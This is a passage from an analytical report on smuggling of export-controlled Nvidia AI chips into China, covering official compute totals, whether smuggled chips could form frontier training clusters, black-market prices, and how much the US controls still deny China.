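These shares assume that the official total includes smuggled chips. The English account doesn't give the precision used for that total, but the Xinhua story *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives it as 16-bit. The 1.61 million H100e figure is therefore the right one, unless officials used the doubled speeds that chipmakers often advertise, which rely on skipping some of the calculations.

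That is fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million H100e for hardware in China, but it implies less smuggling. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful and Chinese-made chips from it leaves about 250,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The remainder could be as low as 50,000 or as high as 590,000, depending on where in ChinaTalk's range the Chinese-made chips fall. Officials may also have left out chips that weren't yet in use, or missed some private data centres.

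The rapid growth of the official figure is another reason for caution. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reported 780,000 petaflops in late August 2025, so the total doubled in about four months. At 16-bit precision, that would mean China added some 820,000 H100e, nearly half of all the hardware in ChinaTalk's count, when H20 imports had collapsed. The August figure may have been some months old, but it seems more likely that officials changed what they counted than that capacity grew so quickly.

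The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous edition of the annual report, put China's overall computing capacity at 280,000 petaflops at 32-bit precision. That figure was calculated on a different basis from the newer number, so the two can't be compared directly. A forecast by the market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, reported by Gu, put intelligent computing capacity at 1.04 million petaflops for 2025, about a third below the official total.

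The government also can't observe all of this capacity directly. At the end of December 2025, its national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), just over half of the total the government later published for that date. By the end of March 2026, the platform had connected 1.37 million of 1.88 million petaflops (CGTN 2026).

The official total makes it more believable that China had 1.5 to 2 million H100e of hardware at the end of 2025, but it is too uncertain to show how much of that was smuggled. Overall, the best estimate is that a quarter to a third was smuggled, and anything from about 15% to 50% is plausible.

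### What happened in 2026

Lawful imports were expected to make smuggling less important in 2026. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be lawfully imported H200s and 25% would be Huawei Ascends. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad illegally through proxies. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, the total is 800,000 H100e, including some 480,000 H200s.

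By Grunewald's own later estimate, only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, a twelfth of the number the forecast implied. Licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 per customer, according to King, so the national total was about half of one customer's limit.

Without those H200s, China would acquire about 360,000 H100e in 2026 instead of 800,000, if everything else in the forecast proved right. The same amount of illegal supply would then make up a third of the year's acquisitions instead of 15%.

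The smuggled share of all hardware in China changes more slowly, because a year's acquisitions are small compared with the existing stock. Starting from ChinaTalk's amounts and counting the whole illegal part of the forecast as smuggled chips gives a share of about 26% at the end of 2026. The share would have fallen to 22% if the H200s had arrived as forecast. If smugglers instead brought in another 312,000 H100e in 2026, the same amount ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, it would be about 32%.

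Nobody has published a comparable estimate of smuggling in 2026. The shortage of legal H200s gave buyers a reason to keep using smugglers, but Epoch AI thought the exposure of several large operations might have reduced smuggling.

The Chinese government's figures suggest much faster growth than the forecast did. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported 2.4 million petaflops at the end of June, up 50.9% since the end of 2025. That is an increase of about 820,000 H100e in six months, more than twice the 360,000 calculated above for the whole year. To account for most of the increase, Huawei would have to make chips at a rate of about two million a year, which McGuire calls a very aggressive assumption for 2026. Some of the increase could come from chips that companies had bought earlier but first switched on during those six months, and some could come from another change in what officials count.

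Even the June total is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's claim that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which could mean about 2.1 million H100e. The June total equals about 2.4 million H100e, and by ChinaTalk's figures, lawful and Chinese-made chips already made up nearly 1.4 million of that at the end of 2025. That leaves about a million for all smuggled chips and any other chips added in 2026. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high, the chips it counts provide less computing per watt than the Supermicro servers used for the conversion, or the Chinese government's total leaves out a great many smuggled chips.

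## Whether smuggled chips can form clusters that train leading models

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had enough computing power to train about 20 leading AI models at the same time. But someone would have to gather them into clusters first, and most of the sales that reporters have traced involved far too few chips to train even one. A few were large enough, though, and a US official has claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on a cluster of banned chips.

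### How many chips a training run needs

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. That total is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (the utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds.

The H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 13,000 would be enough.

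Here is the same arithmetic for some of the known or alleged sales:

| Chips | Operations in 100 days | Time needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 H100s, a common order size for one trader in 2024 | 8.5 × 10^23 | 32 years |
| 2,400 H100s, the electrical appliance company's order | 8.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 4,800 H100s, the largest single deal reported in 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| All 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case, half of them B200s | 4.5 × 10^26 | 22 days |

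The last row assumes that one developer got every chip in the Supermicro case, which nobody has alleged.

The 40% utilisation and the 100 days could both vary. If poor networking cut utilisation to 25%, the same run would need about 47,000 H100s. If the developer did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, it might need only about 15,000, although lower precision makes accurate training harder.

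A developer with too few chips can also train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that the developer could do better by starting later. In nine months, about 11,000 H100s or 4,700 B200s could perform 10^26 operations. The largest deal reported in 2024 would therefore have supplied less than half the chips needed, but the same number of B200s would be just enough.

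### What a leading model takes

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

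This is less than outsiders had assumed. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power, and lowered his guess to about 25,000 after the disclosure. The lower estimate makes smuggling look like a greater threat to export controls, because far more buyers could plausibly obtain 25,000 H100s than 50,000.

But Kaplan was describing only most of the models, and Nesov points out that the strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have taken more compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov uses as an example, training it in 100 days would need about 88,000 H100s or 39,000 B200s. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would need about 146,000 H100s in the same time.

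A Chinese developer with 29,000 H100s might still be unable to train a model as good as Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for the low totals. Some of those algorithms are presumably secret, and developers without them would need more chips to get the same result.

Developing a model also takes computing beyond the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of what OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent the rest on things like experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. A company that wants to develop a model whose final run takes 10^26 operations should therefore expect to need more than twice that many in total.

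This extra work is much easier to do on scattered chips. An experiment that needs 200 chips can run in a different city from one that needs 500, and servers generating synthetic data don't need to communicate with each other. Much of reinforcement learning can also be spread out, because generating the model's attempts at tasks is inference, and only the step that updates the model needs a tightly connected cluster. So a developer can put its best chips in one large cluster and use small batches of smuggled servers for nearly everything else.

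The largest American sites are far bigger than a 10^26 FLOP training run requires. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the top three in November as Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at roughly 700,000 H100e, slightly more than its median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

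Epoch AI warns that the buildings in a data centre on its list may not be networked together, so a site isn't necessarily one cluster, and the owners use some of the chips for inference. But the gap is still enormous. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a cluster that matched today's largest site would be less than a third of the size of the largest a year from now.

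### From scattered chips to a cluster

The most serious obstacle is that different people own the chips. Traders in 2024 described orders of 200 to 300 chips, so a buyer would need roughly 100 to 150 such orders to collect 29,000. A university or start-up that buys a few servers cannot build a frontier cluster this way.

A large company with a good supplier could still assemble such a cluster. A third of the B200s in the Supermicro case would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The vendor Gate of the Era handled almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025. That would be roughly 9,500 chips at the average price in the Financial Times report, though they probably went to many customers. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, so a rich buyer could also acquire servers from owners who aren't using them, though this would be slow and expensive.

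Chips of different generations don't work well together. All the chips normally have to exchange results before starting the next step of training, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. If a developer split the work equally between 10,000 B200s and 10,000 H100s, the B200s would spend more than half their time waiting, and the whole cluster would be about 12% slower than the B200s on their own. Engineers can avoid this by giving the faster chips more of the work or by using the H100s for something else. Mixing generations therefore makes a cluster more expensive but doesn't prevent developers from building one. There also seem to be enough of the newest chips to avoid mixing, since about half of the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 are Blackwells.

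Networking is a bigger problem for individual cards than for servers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's own links connect H100s at up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip. The common PCIe 4.0 connection moves 64 gigabytes a second, about a fourteenth as much. Individual cards made up more than half of the marketplace listings that Grunewald and Fist found. They can run small models but are very poorly suited to training a large one.

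Someone who buys complete eight-chip servers gets the fast links inside each server but still needs network cards, switches and many cables to connect the servers to one another. If the servers are in one place, this is mainly an expense, since Chinese companies know how to do it. DeepSeek, for example, reported training its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

Connecting servers in different cities is much harder, because the results have to travel farther over slower links. Developers can reduce the traffic by having each site work longer between exchanges, but this complicates the training and can make the model worse. Chips bought in many small purchases and kept in different cities are therefore difficult to use as one large cluster.

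Power and cooling are unlikely to prevent buyers from building a large cluster of smuggled chips. Grunewald's figure of over 100 megawatts for the Supermicro servers implies about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a cluster of 29,000 H100s would need about 36 megawatts, less than 4% of New Carlisle's capacity. ChinaTalk found that China has partly empty data centres. Nvidia's 72-chip racks need liquid cooling, which not every site has, but buyers can choose air-cooled servers with eight chips each. At worst, they would have to wait for a building upgrade.

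Repairs matter more, and they are the basis of Nvidia's argument that data centres built from smuggled chips are a losing proposition. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of chips fail each year. A cluster of 29,000 would lose about four a day, or 400 over a 100-day run. At $50,000 each, the replacements would cost $20 million, compared with about $1.45 billion for the original chips. A failure can also stop the whole job. Developers regularly save progress and restart from the last save, but if each failure set the job back half an hour, the cluster would lose 8% of its time. If smuggled chips failed four times as often, replacements would still add less than 6% to the cost of the chips. The lost time would be a much bigger problem, at a third of each day, unless the operator found ways to restart faster.

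A cluster's usefulness therefore depends a lot on how quickly someone can repair it. In 2025, Chinese vendors were advertising testing and after-sales support for smuggled B200s, usually sold as ready-to-use servers, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. The Decoder describes an alleged scheme in which dealers dismantled servers abroad, moved the hardware through customs under false pretences and reassembled it in China. People who can do that can presumably also replace a broken part. The scheme reportedly used eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain than larger systems. The lack of official support raises costs, especially for large training clusters, but it doesn't appear to be prohibitive.

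Firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, is currently only a nuisance, because an owner who can't get updates can keep using an old version that works. The Decoder suggests that Nvidia's location-tracking software could make smuggled hardware significantly harder to run if widely adopted. A tool that only reports a chip's location won't do much if the owner never installs it, but if future chips did not work until they passed a location check, smugglers might have nothing useful to sell. Firmware is therefore the one technical obstacle that could become an actual barrier, although such a check would do little about chips already in China.

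### Plans in the western desert

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips in the deserts of western China. It based the report on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes 39 planned sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with 70% of the processing capacity (about 80,500 H100s and H200s) in one place.

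If someone built that cluster, its 80,500 H100s could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months. Bloomberg thought the site could train models like DeepSeek's but would still be much smaller than American facilities, according to an excerpt in skybrian-links' *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*.

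There is much less evidence that anyone has built the data centres planned for 115,000 Nvidia chips. Reporters confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu County, in Xinjiang (The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*). By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Construction doesn't show that a data centre will open or that it will use Nvidia chips. US officials doubted that China could get so many banned chips.

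Their doubts seem reasonable. The plan called for nearly as many chips as the CNAS median for all smuggling in 2024, and the local governments that approved the projects didn't have to find the chips. One company's proposal for a first phase is more believable. AleksandarK's *China Plans to Deploy 115,000 NVIDIA AI GPUs Across 36 Data Centers* lists 625 H100 servers for that phase, which would be 5,000 chips at eight per server, although the article gives the total as about 2,000. Even 5,000 H100s would need nearly 20 months for a training run of 10^26 operations.

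The plans are good evidence of what Chinese companies wanted and how openly they wrote it down, but not that 115,000 smuggled chips are in the desert. Even finding H200s at one of these sites would no longer prove smuggling, since the US now licenses some H200 exports.

### Chips that seem to be installed

The security firm Lava found 32 B300s on China Telecom's network, enough to fill only four servers. At 40% utilisation, they would need about a century to perform 10^26 operations. Tom's Hardware reports that Lava couldn't determine the chips' physical location, so the finding doesn't quite establish that they are in China. There may be many more B300s on parts of the network that Lava couldn't see, but nothing it found points to a training cluster.

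Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is one of China's leading developers. Bloomberg obtained financing documents describing a deal Moonshot signed in August 2026 to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips for 432 million yuan, about $65 million. According to the documents, the servers are in Qingyang, a national computing hub in western China. They belong to Lingmeixin, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

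Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Supermicro deny doing business with the companies involved, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had an export licence for the servers.

The evidence that the servers exist is stronger than the evidence that Moonshot rented them. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank against the servers and the contract with Moonshot, and a bank would normally check that both exist. But the bank may have checked the servers more carefully than the contract, and Moonshot's denial is specific.

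32 servers hold only 256 chips, if each has the usual eight, and would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. If a leading developer really agreed to pay that for 256 chips, it probably had no easy way to get thousands.

### Claims that developers trained on them

The strongest claims concern DeepSeek. In December 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. The chips had allegedly come through sham data centres abroad, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such data centres (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)).

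In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Arab News's version of the story.

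The official's account goes further than the other evidence because it covers chips, a site and a training run. But it comes from one anonymous person, with no documents, and may not be independent of The Information's report two months earlier. According to Deccan Herald's version of the story, the official added that the model probably relied on distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models. So even if DeepSeek trained on Blackwells, the model's quality wouldn't show how many the company had.

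The Decoder describes the earlier allegation as involving thousands of chips, but how many thousands matters a great deal. With 2,000 B200s, DeepSeek could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, several times less than a leading training run uses. With 5,000, it could reach 10^26 in about eight and a half months.

Moonshot faces a similar accusation. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

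Kratsios had said a year earlier that chip smuggling got too much attention, so he wasn't inclined to overstate it. But his statement combines servers that Moonshot acquired with chips in Thailand. Any use Moonshot made of the chips in Thailand was remote access. He didn't say where the acquired servers were, how many there were, or whether Moonshot had trained K3 on them or on the chips in Thailand. His use of "likely" also suggests that the government had better evidence about who had the chips than about what they did with them.

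Together, the DeepSeek and Moonshot allegations make it more likely than not that at least one leading Chinese developer has done some of its training on smuggled Blackwells. There is no public evidence of a smuggled cluster with tens of thousands of chips. But a cluster of 13,000 B200s would need only around 16 megawatts at the Supermicro ratio, and a data centre of that size could easily escape notice.

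### What smuggled chips are good for

Smuggled chips are well suited to inference, where the obstacles to building a cluster make little difference. A server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI's figures, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A single smuggled server can therefore run a very large model for users. An H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so the same model would need two of them.

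Many developers would still rather use the chips for training. Epoch AI notes that ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run inference on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, partly because Huawei's software is much less reliable for large runs. A smuggled server is therefore worth more to a developer than its share of China's computing power suggests.

Smuggled chips are also easily enough for smaller training runs and experiments. The electrical appliance company's 2,400 H100s would have made a slightly larger cluster than the H800 cluster DeepSeek used for V3, with faster links between chips. A company could buy that many in a single order. Experiments and other research use more computing power than final training runs, so this may be where smuggled chips help Chinese developers most, and outsiders would hardly be able to detect it.

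Frontier runs are possible but much harder. A developer with the right supplier could plausibly collect the 13,000 B200s needed for 10^26 operations, and it wouldn't have to rely on smuggled chips alone. For example, a company with 10,000 legally acquired H800s could add 19,000 smuggled H100s, although the H800s' slower links would slow the H100s somewhat. One or two Chinese companies have quite plausibly done something like this. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 64,000 B200s for 100 days. That is nearly half the Blackwells that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025, and it seems unlikely that any one company could get that many.

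Moonshot's behaviour suggests that smuggled supply isn't enough for its next model. In July 2026 it was looking for more Blackwells to train Kimi K4, which would be significantly larger than K3 (Chen 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). It then arranged to spend $150 million on access to Blackwells in Indonesia, but dropped the deal when the US announced its November rule on remote access (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Moonshot would have had much less reason to look abroad if it could easily have assembled a large smuggled cluster at home.

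## What the controls still deny China despite the leakage

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably delivered about a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese companies would have bought if the United States had never restricted sales. That estimate depends on a guess about what the companies would have bought, so it needs checking against what chips cost in China, how much computing power the country has, and how good its models are.

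### The leakage rate

Companies have sold about 20 million H100e worldwide since 2022, according to the Epoch AI data that King uses. If Chinese buyers would have bought 15% to 20% of that without controls, or 3 to 4 million H100e, then Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is 17% to 22% of what they would have bought.

The 15–20% is an assumption. China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but American spending on AI has grown enormously since then. McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which would give China about an eighth of the two countries' combined spending. He blames China's low spending mainly on the chip shortage, so its share would presumably have been higher without the controls.

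The table shows the leakage rate for different shares of world sales:

| Smuggled through 2025 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e (bottom of Epoch AI's interval) | 15% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk's median) | 23% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median) | 33% | 22% | 17% | 13% |
| 1.6 million (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 80% | 53% | 40% | 32% |

The 10% column is close to a lower limit for what China's share would have been without the controls. Even with the controls, about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including chips made in China, has ended up there, and Chinese companies are very unlikely to have bought less if there had been no controls.

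The leakage rate also changes from year to year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, companies sold roughly 5 million of the 20 million H100e in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggling in those years, 159,000 and 480,000, imply leakage rates of 17–22% and 20–27%. Smuggling tripled, but the leakage rate rose only a little because the rest of the world was also buying far more.

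On the same trend, companies will sell about 30 million H100e in 2026. If smugglers match their 2025 deliveries, the leakage rate will fall to 8–11%. To keep it at the 2025 level, they would have to bring in about 1.2 million H100e that year.

SemiAnalysis's much higher estimate of smuggling doesn't necessarily imply a much higher leakage rate. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). It excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China and could mean about 2.1 million H100e. If all of it had arrived by the end of 2025, the leakage rate would be 53–70%. But the estimate dates from November 2026, by which time Chinese companies might have bought 7–9 million H100e if there had been no controls, so the rate would be 22–30%.

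The trade statistics that Nanos and colleagues cite in support of the claim also fit a moderate rate. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, mostly because the servers travel through other countries. The better evidence is that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures average $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. They estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Even if all of it was controlled chips bound for China, it would come to about 200,000 to 400,000 H100e, or 3–9% of what China might have bought that year. This is a minimum, because Nanos and colleagues suspect that even more chips travel through the United States.

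If China has 10% of the world's computing power and would have had 15–20% without the controls, they have denied it between a third and a half of that larger share. But ChinaTalk puts the computing power Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, including rented chips, at 2.84 million H100e, or 71% to 95% of the 3 to 4 million they might have bought. By then, renting had done more than smuggling to undo the controls.

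### What buyers pay

If smugglers supplied as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, those companies would pay about the same as buyers elsewhere. In 2024 they nearly did. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than the same chips in the United States, and the Financial Times found that some Nvidia chips, including A100s, were cheaper to rent in China. The low rents are weaker evidence of plentiful smuggling than the purchase prices, because Chinese companies had bought many A100s lawfully and some data centres had no customers. Still, critics of the controls could reasonably have cited both findings in 2024.

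By late 2026, a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chip, cost far more in China than in the United States. The table tracks the server's asking price. *倒卖B300*, from the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, puts the US factory price at about $550,000.

| Date | Asking price in China | Multiple of US factory price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.1 |
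| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 |

The April, September and October prices are from 财经杂志. The late 2025 and June prices are from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which summarises Financial Times interviews with traders. The December price is from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million.

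These are asking prices, and many of the people quoting them have nothing to sell. 财经杂志 followed a middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August to trade B300s and hadn't completed a deal two months later. One night he waited outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and found 40 or 50 other middlemen there. Three of the owner's staff eventually turned up, but no deal came of it. When he came closest to a sale, another representative would sell one server only if the buyer also agreed to buy eight more for later delivery.

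Ferreira writes that finding restricted chips in Shenzhen only takes asking the right person, while resellers quoted by 方 say B300s have sold out. Both could be true if sellers are quoting prices for servers they don't have.

Rents also point to scarcity, and they are harder to fake because a customer soon notices if there is no server. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% in the weeks after mid-November, 方 reports, while in the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The documents about Moonshot's alleged deal in August implied a rent four and a half times the American rate.

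Buyers are bidding up old hardware too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled, to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers were adapting gaming cards for AI work. Buyers would not pay that much for an A100 server if smugglers could easily supply newer ones.

Prices could be high because supply fell or because demand rose, and both probably happened. Either way, high prices limit what a company can do. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 13,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost roughly $0.9 billion at the American factory price and $4.9 billion at the December price in China.

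Critics of the controls are right that a ban rewards smugglers. According to 财经杂志, restaurant owners, gold dealers and Bitcoin miners have all tried to get into the B300 trade. But a fivefold markup that lasts for months also means smugglers are delivering far fewer chips than buyers want.

### The H20 ban and the H200 permission

Two changes in US rules were abrupt enough to serve as rough natural experiments. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of a chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally, and in January 2026 it allowed sales of a much better one.

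In the roughly five quarters before the 2025 restriction, Chinese companies bought about 220,000 H100e of H20s, or 44,000 a quarter. The smuggling that the Financial Times found over about three months of the restriction also comes to about 44,000 H100e, so it roughly replaced the arithmetic speed lost to the restriction. But smugglers brought in only about 24,000 chips, compared with some 300,000 H20s bought in an average quarter. Since the H20's main strength is its fast memory, the smuggled chips replaced much less of the lost inference capacity.

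Not all of the 44,000 H100e was smuggled in response to the restriction. Smuggling was already under way, and the B200 reached the Chinese black market in May 2025, which would have attracted buyers anyway. Slightly better evidence of the restriction's effect comes from July, when Washington lifted it and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI, though it is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing limited H20 imports.

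Lawful and smuggled chips are partial substitutes. A ban on a weaker chip pushes some buyers towards smugglers, so it reduces China's supply by less than the lost lawful sales. Allowing lawful sales should reduce smuggling, but it can still increase China's total supply.

The H200 permission should have tested this, but very few of the chips entered China, partly because Beijing did not allow even limited purchases until July 2026. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that analysts say Beijing's aim in allowing them was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company has an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but must keep most of them outside the mainland.

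About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. If that is right, the Chinese government was holding back almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. But the number comes from two unnamed people and is surprisingly high. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong together, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nearly all of the 600,000 would therefore have had to arrive in the four months after his testimony. At $25,000 each, they would have cost about $15 billion, which should be visible in Nvidia's accounts.

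Chip prices in China reflect Beijing's limits as well as American controls. By late October, AsiaOne reports, the price of an H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, to over 6 million yuan (about $900,000). Washington was licensing H200 exports during most of that year, so Beijing's limits account for much of the increase. The B300's price is better evidence of what American controls achieve, because Washington still doesn't allow its sale to China.

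McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get permission for better chips. Washington then permitted a better chip, and Beijing still let in only a few. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwells, but its behaviour now looks more like a real effort to reduce China's dependence on American hardware. Chinese officials reportedly want companies to save their H200s for training and use Chinese chips for inference.

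Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that Nvidia can legally export, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly twice what China spent on H20s.

H200 sales to China haven't taken off, which complicates the arguments both for and against the controls. Defenders of the controls can't attribute all of China's chip shortage in 2026 to American policy. And if Beijing keeps out chips that Washington allows, ending the controls wouldn't do much to recover the lost sales that Huang says are strengthening Huawei. Critics can reply that the controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers, which may be true, but lifting them now wouldn't necessarily restore that trust.

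### Computing power in China and the United States

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

China can't close that gap with its own chips any time soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, is about one seventh as fast as a B300. Together, these differences mean that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

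They expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. US rules keep the best lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can. Huawei hopes to make up for this by building larger chips, stacking layers of circuits, and linking thousands of chips into one system. But the stacked Ascend chips aren't due until 2030, about two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to do something similar. Linking thousands of chips also means that the more distant ones have slower connections to each other.

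Memory could be an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign supplies, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. It also calculates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's output is still large compared with smuggling. If each chip is half as fast as an H100, 1.5 million chips would provide up to 750,000 H100e in one year, more than Epoch AI's median for everything smuggled through 2025. Stopping all smuggling would therefore leave China with a substantial and growing supply. But restrictions on chipmaking equipment are much of the reason this supply isn't larger. These are separate from the restrictions that chip smugglers evade, so a count of smuggled Nvidia chips doesn't show whether the equipment restrictions work.

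They also weaken the argument that lost American sales strengthen Huawei. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. More customers would bring in more revenue and perhaps help Huawei improve its software, but they wouldn't provide the machines or memory it lacks.

American exports could increase China's computing power much faster than Huawei can. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. By the autumn, about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland.

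### How far Chinese models trail

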